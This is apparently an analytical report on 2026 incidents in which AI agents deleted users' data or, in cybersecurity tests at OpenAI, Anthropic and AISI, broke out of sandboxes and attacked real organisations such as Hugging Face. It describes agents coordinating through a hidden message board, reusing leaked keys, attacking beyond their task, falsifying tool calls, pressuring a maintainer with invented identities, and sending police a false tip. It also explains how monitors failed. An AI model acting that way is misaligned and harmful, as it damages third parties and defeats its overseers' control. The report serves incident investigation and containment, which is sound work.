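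Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows unless the user installs WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. The sandbox might not have saved the files anyway, because it allows writing inside the project folder. If the developer started the agent there, as people usually do, the deleted files were in the permitted area. A disposable copy or a daily backup to another machine would have protected them.

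The same kind of link also causes problems for sandboxes. While building Cowork, Anthropic found that the software has to work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there. Otherwise, a link inside a permitted folder can lead to files outside it. An agent can follow such a link by accident, without an attacker directing it.

### Which controls would have mattered

| Control | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS | 48,218 files |
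|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable environment | absent: development used live data | absent: the agent changed a live system | present for testing, but with a production key in reach | absent: the agent could delete the original files |
| Scoped credential | absent: normal access included live data | absent: the role was too broad | absent: the token covered the account | irrelevant: ordinary file access was enough |
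| Hard limit on time | probably irrelevant | unclear | irrelevant: one request | of little use: 103 seconds |
| Record of the action | present: the conversation | present: internal post-mortem | present: the request to Railway | present: the script's own log |
| Backup out of the agent's reach | present: rollback worked | unclear | present, but the customer didn't know | absent |

The incidents fit the damage inequality fairly well. In the cases with a known duration, the harm happened too fast for a time limit to prevent it, so the outcome depended on what the agent could access.

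All four incidents left records, which prevented none of them but mattered afterwards as evidence. The strongest record was the request to Railway, because Railway could confirm it independently of the customer and the agent. The script's log in the last case is weaker because the agent wrote the script, although a log that counts 55,550 deletions does not look like an attempt to hide them.

The final loss depended mostly on whether a copy of the data survived. Replit's customer and PocketOS recovered their data because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy, while the Windows developer apparently had no other copy. Both recoveries relied on ordinary backups, not the kind of experimental rollback software that researchers have tested. The main requirement was that deleting the original didn't also delete the backups.

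Written instructions were present in at least two of the cases and failed in both. These cases can't show how often instructions fail, because the press doesn't report on agents that follow an instruction such as "don't touch production".

### How many such cases there are

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that protect data and monitor agents, so it benefits if customers see such damage as common. That doesn't make the cases false, but it's a reason to ask how the company decided what to include. The total could count a deleted production database and a single overwritten file as one case each.

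Even if every entry were accurate, the list of 188 accidents would give only a minimum count. It would show that agents can do harm without being attacked, but four well-documented cases show this almost as well. Nobody has counted the runs, so the list can't provide a failure rate. In a million comparable runs, 188 accidents would be about one in 5,300, and in a billion, about one in 5.3 million.

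Counts also depend on whether the unit is an incident or a report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, has five reports on the Replit case and three on the PocketOS case, which it lists separately under *Railway API*. Counting each report as an incident would give eight incidents instead of two.

Many smaller cases never get such an entry or a careful investigation. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware described two more losses on personal machines in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* and *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Codex users reported similar deletions in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, including one of 370 gigabytes outside the project folder. These posts are unverified. One user asked for the Stop button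 to end the running command and everything it had started, so that no orphaned process could go on deleting files.

### Why contained failures stay out of sight

When an agent deletes the wrong folder in a disposable environment, the developer starts a new environment and keeps working. No outage follows and no customers are affected, so the mistake is rarely reported. The same mistake on a live system can end up on X with a screenshot. Accident reports therefore underrepresent the cases where the controls contained the damage, which makes them a poor guide to whether the controls work.

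Suppose agents try to delete the wrong folder in 1,000 runs, 600 in disposable environments and 400 on people's real files. If a tenth of the people who lose real files write about it, and nobody reports the failures in disposable environments, the public sees 40 accidents. A reader of those 40 reports can't tell whether disposable environments contained 600 failures, six or none.

None of the four cases above had a fully working disposable environment, but for the same reason, this is weak statistical evidence that such environments help. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. If 60% of runs had no sandbox and sandboxes made no difference, four accidents picked at random would all lack one about 13% of the time. Tracing each accident step by step gives a better argument for disposable environments. The Windows script would have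 emptied a copy instead of the original, and an agent in a staging environment with no production token could not have deleted PocketOS's database.

Who reports an incident, and when, also distorts the record. A founder in a crisis has good reasons to publish at once, and Crane wrote that he got a reply from Railway's chief executive after raising the matter on X. But he posted before the recovery, and his description of three months of lost bookings kept circulating after Railway had restored them. A large company has reasons to say nothing, as Amazon did until a newspaper printed the story. The published cases may therefore over-represent small firms and individuals, who also tend to have weaker backups.

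Accounts of these incidents can pick up errors as they spread. Mallett's article says that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is made by a separate company that buys access to Anthropic's model. Some accounts also blame the agent wrongly. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping uncommitted work, then found that one of the developer's own tools was resetting the folder each time it checked for updates. With a log of which program issued each command, the developer could have identified the cause within minutes.

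Companies could fill much of the gap with data they probably already have. Replit could count how often customers roll back its agent's changes. Railway could publish how many deletions customers cancel during the 48-hour window, and how many of those were made through the API. That count would include deletions by scripts and by people who changed their minds, unless agents had separate credentials. Still, a cancelled deletion is very close to a record of a contained failure, and the public evidence currently includes almost none of these failures.

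## Test runs that reached real systems in 2026

AI developers test new models in sandboxes and keep the transcripts, so they see failures that customers never report. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, each discovered that agents in such tests had acted against real organisations. All three were running cybersecurity tests, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target, and had switched off safeguards that block such work in commercial products. These agents were far more likely than an ordinary coding assistant to look for a way around a control. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often accidents happen in everyday use, though they did test disposable environments, hard limits and logs under demanding conditions.

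### A package service that every run could reach

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. Agents that needed software got it from Artifactory, an internal service that holds copies of public packages, so their containers didn't need direct internet access. According to OpenAI, many runs used the same Artifactory credential.

The containers were disposable, but Artifactory kept what agents wrote to it. An agent left the first file there on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. The shared credential let them do this without breaking in. The notes grew into a message board where agents exchanged methods, files and working keys, so a key found in one run was available to all the others.

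METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents all ran in separate sandboxes, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. When a container reset, the agent inside went back to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board.

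Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a network block. There is about a 70% chance that at least one finds a way. If the agents are isolated, about one gets out on average, but if they share notes, all 1,200 can use any way that one of them finds.

In Lampson's terms, Artifactory was a trusted program outside the confinement. OpenAI trusted it to supply packages, probably rightly. But METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see what others were installing even before they began to communicate.

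OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. By 8 July agents had a new message board, which needed only the permissions for installing packages. Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board existed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication of this kind, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea later, and rebuilding a server doesn't change what a model has learned.

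Keys also remained after the runs ended. On 19 July, agents in a separate test that used a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used it to regain administrator access, although nobody had left a program running there for them.

An operator can look for such routes by starting two runs that should be isolated and checking whether one can leave any trace that the other can find. This check should cover package services, caches, log viewers and shared test targets. The safest fix is to install the packages before the run starts and give the agent no package service. If the agent has to choose its own packages, each run can have its own copy of the service, which costs more but can be discarded with the container.

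### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Agents' activity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | first note on Artifactory | none |
| 26 May | internet access through Artifactory | around this time, an internal team sees the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | scanning of the internal network | an alert leads responders to the test, but on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
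| 4 July | heavy use makes Artifactory unavailable | the next day, responders find that agents have administrator access and take the service offline |
| 7 July | | cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | internet access again, and a new message board | none |
| 11–13 July | intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects it and removes the intruder |
| 19 July | unusual use of internal accounts | an alert comes at 12:03 UTC, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
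| 20 July | | OpenAI and Hugging Face establish the link |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. But when OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. The records and the alarm had both worked, but OpenAI had no rule requiring a halt when an agent crossed a boundary, and no reliable way to pass the finding to the people who could order a halt.

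This failure left *t* in the damage inequality almost unlimited. Once the agents reached Hugging Face, they took about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, according to a Hugging Face count cited by The Decoder. OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

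Hugging Face detected the intrusion but did not know where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". These disposable environments made the attacker harder to follow. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

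OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning. But OpenAI improved its detection after seeing these events, and the alert on 27 June would have been early enough if someone had stopped the test.

### Longer runs and unsolvable tasks

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Despite many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

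Some of these tasks may have no legitimate solution. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part in the board at higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets the model use more tokens to think. To measure the models' full ability, the company had given some agents far larger allowances than its customers can buy.

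These correlations have several possible explanations. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to find the board by accident, even if it is no more inclined to cheat at any one step. A long run is also more likely to still be going when the board gets busy. Hard tasks use up more of an allowance than easy ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of difficulty and length. To do that, OpenAI would have to randomly assign the same tasks to short and long allowances, and include enough solvable tasks for comparison.

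The explanation affects which limit to choose. If every step carries the same small risk, cutting each run to a tenth of its length cuts the risk per run by roughly nine-tenths, but an operator who then starts ten times as many runs faces about the same total risk. Shorter runs would still help if each new agent had to start from nothing, but that stopped being the case once notes survived on Artifactory.

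Agents could get around a limit on one run by passing the work to another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agent that started the main board handed its work to an agent with the same task and a larger budget. METR also describes agents with little budget left agreeing to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the others useful information. A budget for an agent and its sub-agents wouldn't have covered this, because no parent agent had started these agents as a group. Preventing it would have required a limit on the whole test, with a rule for ending all its runs together.

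Ending many runs at once may have helped slow the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including every main coordinator METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, and it thinks the agents' failure to find what they wanted also contributed to the fall. The remaining agents kept taking data until 13 July, so the stop came too late and left too many agents running to count as a successful limit.

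### An open connection in a partner's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents on 30 July, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests involved in all four. The prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

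The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

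In the fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, according to Anthropic. This suggests a simple improvement to the harness, which is to accept "this task cannot be done" as a valid way to finish. Without that option, an agent given an impossible task keeps working until it reaches its limit.

An eight-hour limit would have ended all seven runs early, but it would have prevented only the harm that came after the eighth hour. It also couldn't have recalled the package once other people's systems had installed it. The registry's own security software removed the package. Before starting any agent, the operator could have found the open connection in about a second by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox, which should have been blocked.

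These runs were logged, but nobody had noticed the attacks in the logs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything either. The problem went unnoticed for about six months, from the January incident to 23 July, when Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests.

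In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The statement in the prompt that the agents had no internet access did not provide a second layer. It was false and may have encouraged the agents to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

### Internet access by choice

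AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one type of challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

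Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model, and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The runs weren't independent, so these shares (21% and 3%) can't be read as failure rates. One agent left accounts, files and messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and reused them. GitHub served the same purpose as Artifactory had at OpenAI, even though AISI didn't own it and had isolated the agents in virtual machines. An agent with open internet access can leave something for the next run on almost any public website that accepts text.

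AISI responded much faster than the others. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Traffic crossing the boundary triggered the alert, so detection required no knowledge of AI or the test's rules, and the people who received the alert had the authority to stop everything. But it came three days after the first of the 19 actions, because nobody had built a monitor for the test itself.

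Anthropic had more trouble with open internet access in the autumn, this time outside cybersecurity. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real web forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. In one test involving an ordinary task, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*. The tip came to light two months later. In October, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

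Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so an operator can't assume that only the most capable agents need egress control. The false tip also required no stolen key or software flaw, since any agent that can submit a form can send a false tip to the police. Testing on copies of websites prevents this, though copies are less realistic and somebody has to keep them up to date.

### What the companies changed

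OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work and then changed how they run tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company stopped developing new models.

| Weakness | OpenAI's change | Anthropic's change |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to the internet | far fewer outbound connections, with separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster | no internet by default in cybersecurity tests, then none in any internal evaluation |
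| Isolation of agents' code | virtual machines for high-risk code | stronger isolation for high-risk cybersecurity tests |
| Shared services | Artifactory removed from the research containers | some shared internal services retired, in work that began in April |
| Slow detection | monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes | a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the tool call runs |
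| Nobody stopping the run | staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | the same classifier ends the task and alerts a person |
| Broken tasks | more work on reward loopholes in training | outside testers should confirm that each task is solvable |

OpenAI's two 30-minute periods add up to an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face intrusion, which took many hours, but too slow to save a database that one command can delete. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. Anthropic's classifier can stop faster damage because it acts before the tool call, as long as it detects the danger.

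Anthropic also asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a claim that the agent has no internet access would be false and give it a reason to doubt everything else it sees. The testers should also check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation, and let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test.

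Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's August list includes a shorter limit on running time or tokens. This makes sense for tests of a model's full ability, which short runs would underestimate. But it means both companies depend on isolation and quick detection to limit the damage from very long runs.

Monitors can also fail for the same reason as the agent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read transcripts after a run, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model insisted in its written reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic says its live blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably. A simple network rule would be a useful addition because it triggers on a connection to an outside address, regardless of what the agent has written.

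### Containment or the models

Anthropic's first account described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. The agents had been ordered to attack and told in the prompt that nothing they could reach was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still takes roughly this view, arguing that the cause wasn't a model deciding to break out.

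In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and added clearer signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

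Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The two positions are compatible because the harm required both the open connection and the models' behaviour. Removing either would have prevented most of it, so the blame can't sensibly be divided into percentages.

The OpenAI case is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. The sandbox had no direct internet access, and agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws. A model more willing to give up would have tested the boundary far less often. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and found that the model probed surrounding systems increasingly often over part of its training, where doing so sometimes earned a reward. METR adds that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. But people decided to use a shared credential, to continue after an alert and to restart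 early.

AISI had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they seemed impossible without going out of bounds, and it hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. Yet some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules, and Hugging Face reported an intruder five days before OpenAI's public disclosure. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are, which Out-Law reports some commentators suspected.

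In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when it ran them with the harness and standing instructions from its commercial products. If that reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. They would have found it much harder to do what the 700 did together, but a single agent was enough to start the message board.

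Newer models also behave better, but they are still not safe enough to run without containment. In a simulated version of one Anthropic incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. At 30%, the chance of at least one such action in ten independent runs is 97%. The simulation was built to provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work should be far lower, but companies repeat these tests thousands of times.

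For operators, containment is the better place to start, because they can seal a network quickly but can't retrain a model bought from someone else. Developers can do both, and the OpenAI case gives them a reason to, because a model that learns in training to probe its sandbox will keep looking for flaws the security team has missed.

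## Reconstructing an incident from its records

Investigators have to work out what went wrong before anyone can decide whether to fix the sandbox, the model or the way staff respond to alerts. A post-mortem is an investigation after an incident into what happened, why, and what to change. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still at an early stage in AI safety, and few of the proposed methods have been used on a serious incident. The main exceptions are the 2026 investigations by Hugging Face, Anthropic and METR. Each had far more records than people could read, but the records still had gaps.

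### Five questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Most useful records | What can stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | harness events, operating-system events, network and cloud logs | the order of events, if the clocks disagree |
| What was affected? | cloud and database logs, and the state of each tool before and after the run | what other people did with data they received |
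| Why did the agent do it? | the full transcript, the standing instructions, and access to the same model | whether the reason the model wrote down influenced its actions |
| Which control failed? | the permissions and network rules in force at the time, and every alert with the name of whoever handled it | whether a control that never came into play would have worked |
| Did it happen elsewhere? | transcripts and network logs from all other runs | anything in runs that the search left out |

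*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of an agent's behaviour into three kinds. System factors are present in every run, such as the training data or a fault in the harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular run, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

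They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders can tell that the email triggered the leak and that Microsoft's filters let it through. They can't tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Labelling each text with its source might fix the first problem but wouldn't help with the second. To find out which happened, investigators would need the email as the model received it, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences.

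Public accounts rarely include such records. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) tries to reconstruct three publicly reported incidents, including the Replit deletion, and reaches a weighted completeness of 57.1%. In all three, public sources identified what the agent did and on whose authority, but not the rule that allowed the action or the limits set on the agent. Three cases are a small sample, but the result suggests that outsiders with only press reports will struggle to say which control failed, even though they can describe the damage.

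### Joining three logs

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test files from its cloud storage. The next morning, an accountant reports that thousands of customer invoices are missing. An investigator has the agent's transcript, the network proxy's log and the cloud provider's log.

The cloud log contains no run identifiers, but it records that key k-77 deleted the invoices. The service that issues keys gave k-77 to only one run, r-5107, and the transcript and the proxy log both include that run's identifier.

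The transcript shows the agent starting a script called tidy.py at 14:20:50, but the cloud log shows the first deletion at 14:20:12. One earlier request appears in both records with the same request number, and its two times differ by 41 seconds. The proxy's clock agrees with the provider's. If both are right, the harness's clock was 41 seconds fast, and the script started at 14:20:09, three seconds before the first deletion.

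| Corrected time (UTC) | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:18:02 | transcript | the agent reads a wiki page that describes the folder "exports-old" as test data |
| 14:20:09 | transcript | it runs tidy.py on that folder, writing that the folder holds only test data |
| 14:20:12 to 14:20:58 | cloud log | key k-77 reads and deletes 3,412 files, 3,100 of them invoices |
| 14:20:14 to 14:21:03 | proxy log | run r-5107 sends 52 megabytes to a public file-sharing site |
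| 14:21:05 | transcript | the script prints "finished, 3,412 files" |

The cloud log also records the size of each file, and the total is 52 megabytes, so the script probably uploaded every file as it went. Because tidy.py was already in the project, the transcript contains its name but not its text. The company now has to deal with a leak as well as a deletion, though the uploaded copies may be the quickest way to recover the invoices.

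With one source missing, the investigator would know much less:

- Without the transcript, a misled agent looks the same as a stolen key or a user who ordered the deletion.
- Without the proxy log, nobody learns about the upload, and the reads in the cloud log look like a harmless check.
- Without the cloud log, the investigator knows that 52 megabytes left but not which files, so the company has to treat everything the key could read as leaked.

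Even the full set of records doesn't show whether a stranger has downloaded the files. And if somebody has edited the wiki page since the agent read it, the transcript has the only copy of what the agent saw. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, raises the same problem for outside web pages, which can change or disappear and which the insured company doesn't control.

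*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw assistant, suggests classifying each action by its origin: ordered directly by the user, inferred by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent unprompted, or impossible to determine. In this incident, the agent inferred from a vague request and a wrong wiki page that it should delete the invoices. Nobody asked for the upload, and the transcript shows no sign that the agent opened tidy.py before running it.

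Two controls failed. The key allowed the agent to delete invoices, and the proxy allowed connections to a file-sharing site. To find similar cases, the investigator can search for other runs that read the wiki page, ran tidy.py or contacted the site.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the intrusion into its systems without the agents' transcripts and, at first, without knowing whose agents they were. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline. While shutting the intruder out, staff retrieved logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. They then matched the commands in those logs to Hugging Face's own platform logs, recovering about 17,600 actions and grouping them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 9 to 13 July, longer than the intrusion itself,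 because they include the preparations.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. By its account, the analysis took hours instead of days. METR ran into similar filters during its investigation, until OpenAI gave it access without them. Few companies could arrange such access during an incident, so Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a model in advance seems right.

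Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so their number is a poor measure of the damage. A Hugging Face employee noticed that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud service with the option "DryRun=True", which simulates an action without carrying it out. If the log had recorded only the name of each request, without its arguments, these simulations would have looked like real destructive actions. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

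Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR later had the agents' transcripts and reached a somewhat different conclusion. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 had written about gaining access to the scoring software or learning how it worked, and 89 about finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scoring software was the main motive for around 60%, and solutions or other attempts for roughly 30%. An AI model classified the transcripts, and METR had no time to check the results in detail. If they are right, protecting the solutions better would have removed only part of the agents' motive.

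OpenAI had the transcripts and Hugging Face had the platform logs, and for a week neither company connected them. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats such splits as normal in agent deployments, because several vendors may each hold part of a trace and the metadata often disappears when people copy an agent's output into another system.

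### Searching runs that nobody suspected

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents. To save time, it had used an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

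The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, sub-agents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. That left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to get through those 9.2 million.

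The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring but doesn't prove the scan was thorough. A scan that caught each incident only half the time would still find all four in about 6% of attempts, and Anthropic designed this scan after learning what the four looked like. A stronger test would be to hide a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

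The first scan failed because it left out some transcripts, so choosing what to search needs as much care as the search itself. A search that starts from the runs people believe had internet access will miss any that had it without anyone noticing. It would be safer to start from the scheduler's list of all runs and compare it with a network log of outside connections.

### Estimating what is missing

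METR's two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, it picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts included a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some steps were missing because a container reset had erased them. Most investigators could use this method, since it needs only two records of the same events.

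The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these times and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had recovered the exact times. A harness that writes the time into every entry, as in the invented case above, makes such estimates unnecessary.

METR also found that agents had falsified some tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts, so the recorded command or result wasn't the real one. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests. It couldn't rule out better forgeries, which would be harder to find.

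AI analysts add errors of their own. The ones METR used wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. An analyst's summary also failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Having a model from a different developer check the most important findings would reduce this risk.

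### Why written reasoning is weak evidence of motive

A transcript can contain pages of the model's reasoning before each action, and an investigator can easily treat that reasoning as an honest account of why the model acted. Anthropic did this in July, when it used Claude's repeated statements that the internet was a simulation to explain the attacks. It withdrew that explanation in September.

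Its researchers tested the explanation on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. They showed each tool result from that run, without the surrounding text, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently while pursuing the task.

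Questioning the model afterwards is no more reliable. The researchers cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers just after it had decided to publish the package, but in close to zero by the time it published it. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm if the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

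The wording of a question can reverse a model's answer. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the permission did not. An investigator could quote either answer, so a post-mortem should include the exact question with the reply. The wording of the question could also have shaped the "confession" in the PocketOS case.

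Written reasoning can also make a motive look worse than it is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail and sometimes write about preserving themselves. The sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether blackmail followed.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into plain text. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that it was real. But the tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic calls these results inconclusive.

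The model's written reasoning is still worth saving because it shows which facts the model had taken into account and often reveals a plan early. An investigator should treat it as a suggestion about the cause and test that suggestion in some other way.

### Rerunning the model from a chosen point

Resampling can test whether a piece of evidence in the transcript influenced a harmful action. The researcher restores the transcript up to the moment before the action, runs the model from there many times and counts how often it takes the action. The researcher then changes that one piece of evidence and repeats the runs. If the rate changes, the evidence probably influenced the action.

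Unaltered reruns are necessary because a model's output is partly random, so the original run is only one of many that could have happened. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped an attack when it recognised a real company, which looked like good judgement. In reruns from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

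| Model | Change to the transcript | How often the model proceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | none | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | added signs that the internet is real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | a line stating that the host is live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | none | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | a record showing that the target is an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | a notice on the target's system forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
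| Opus 4.7 | a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

In 88% of reruns with the added signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, up from about 11%. It still proceeded as often as before, so the belief it expressed had little influence on its actions. For Opus 4.7, which already knew that the company was real, the important question was whether it had permission.

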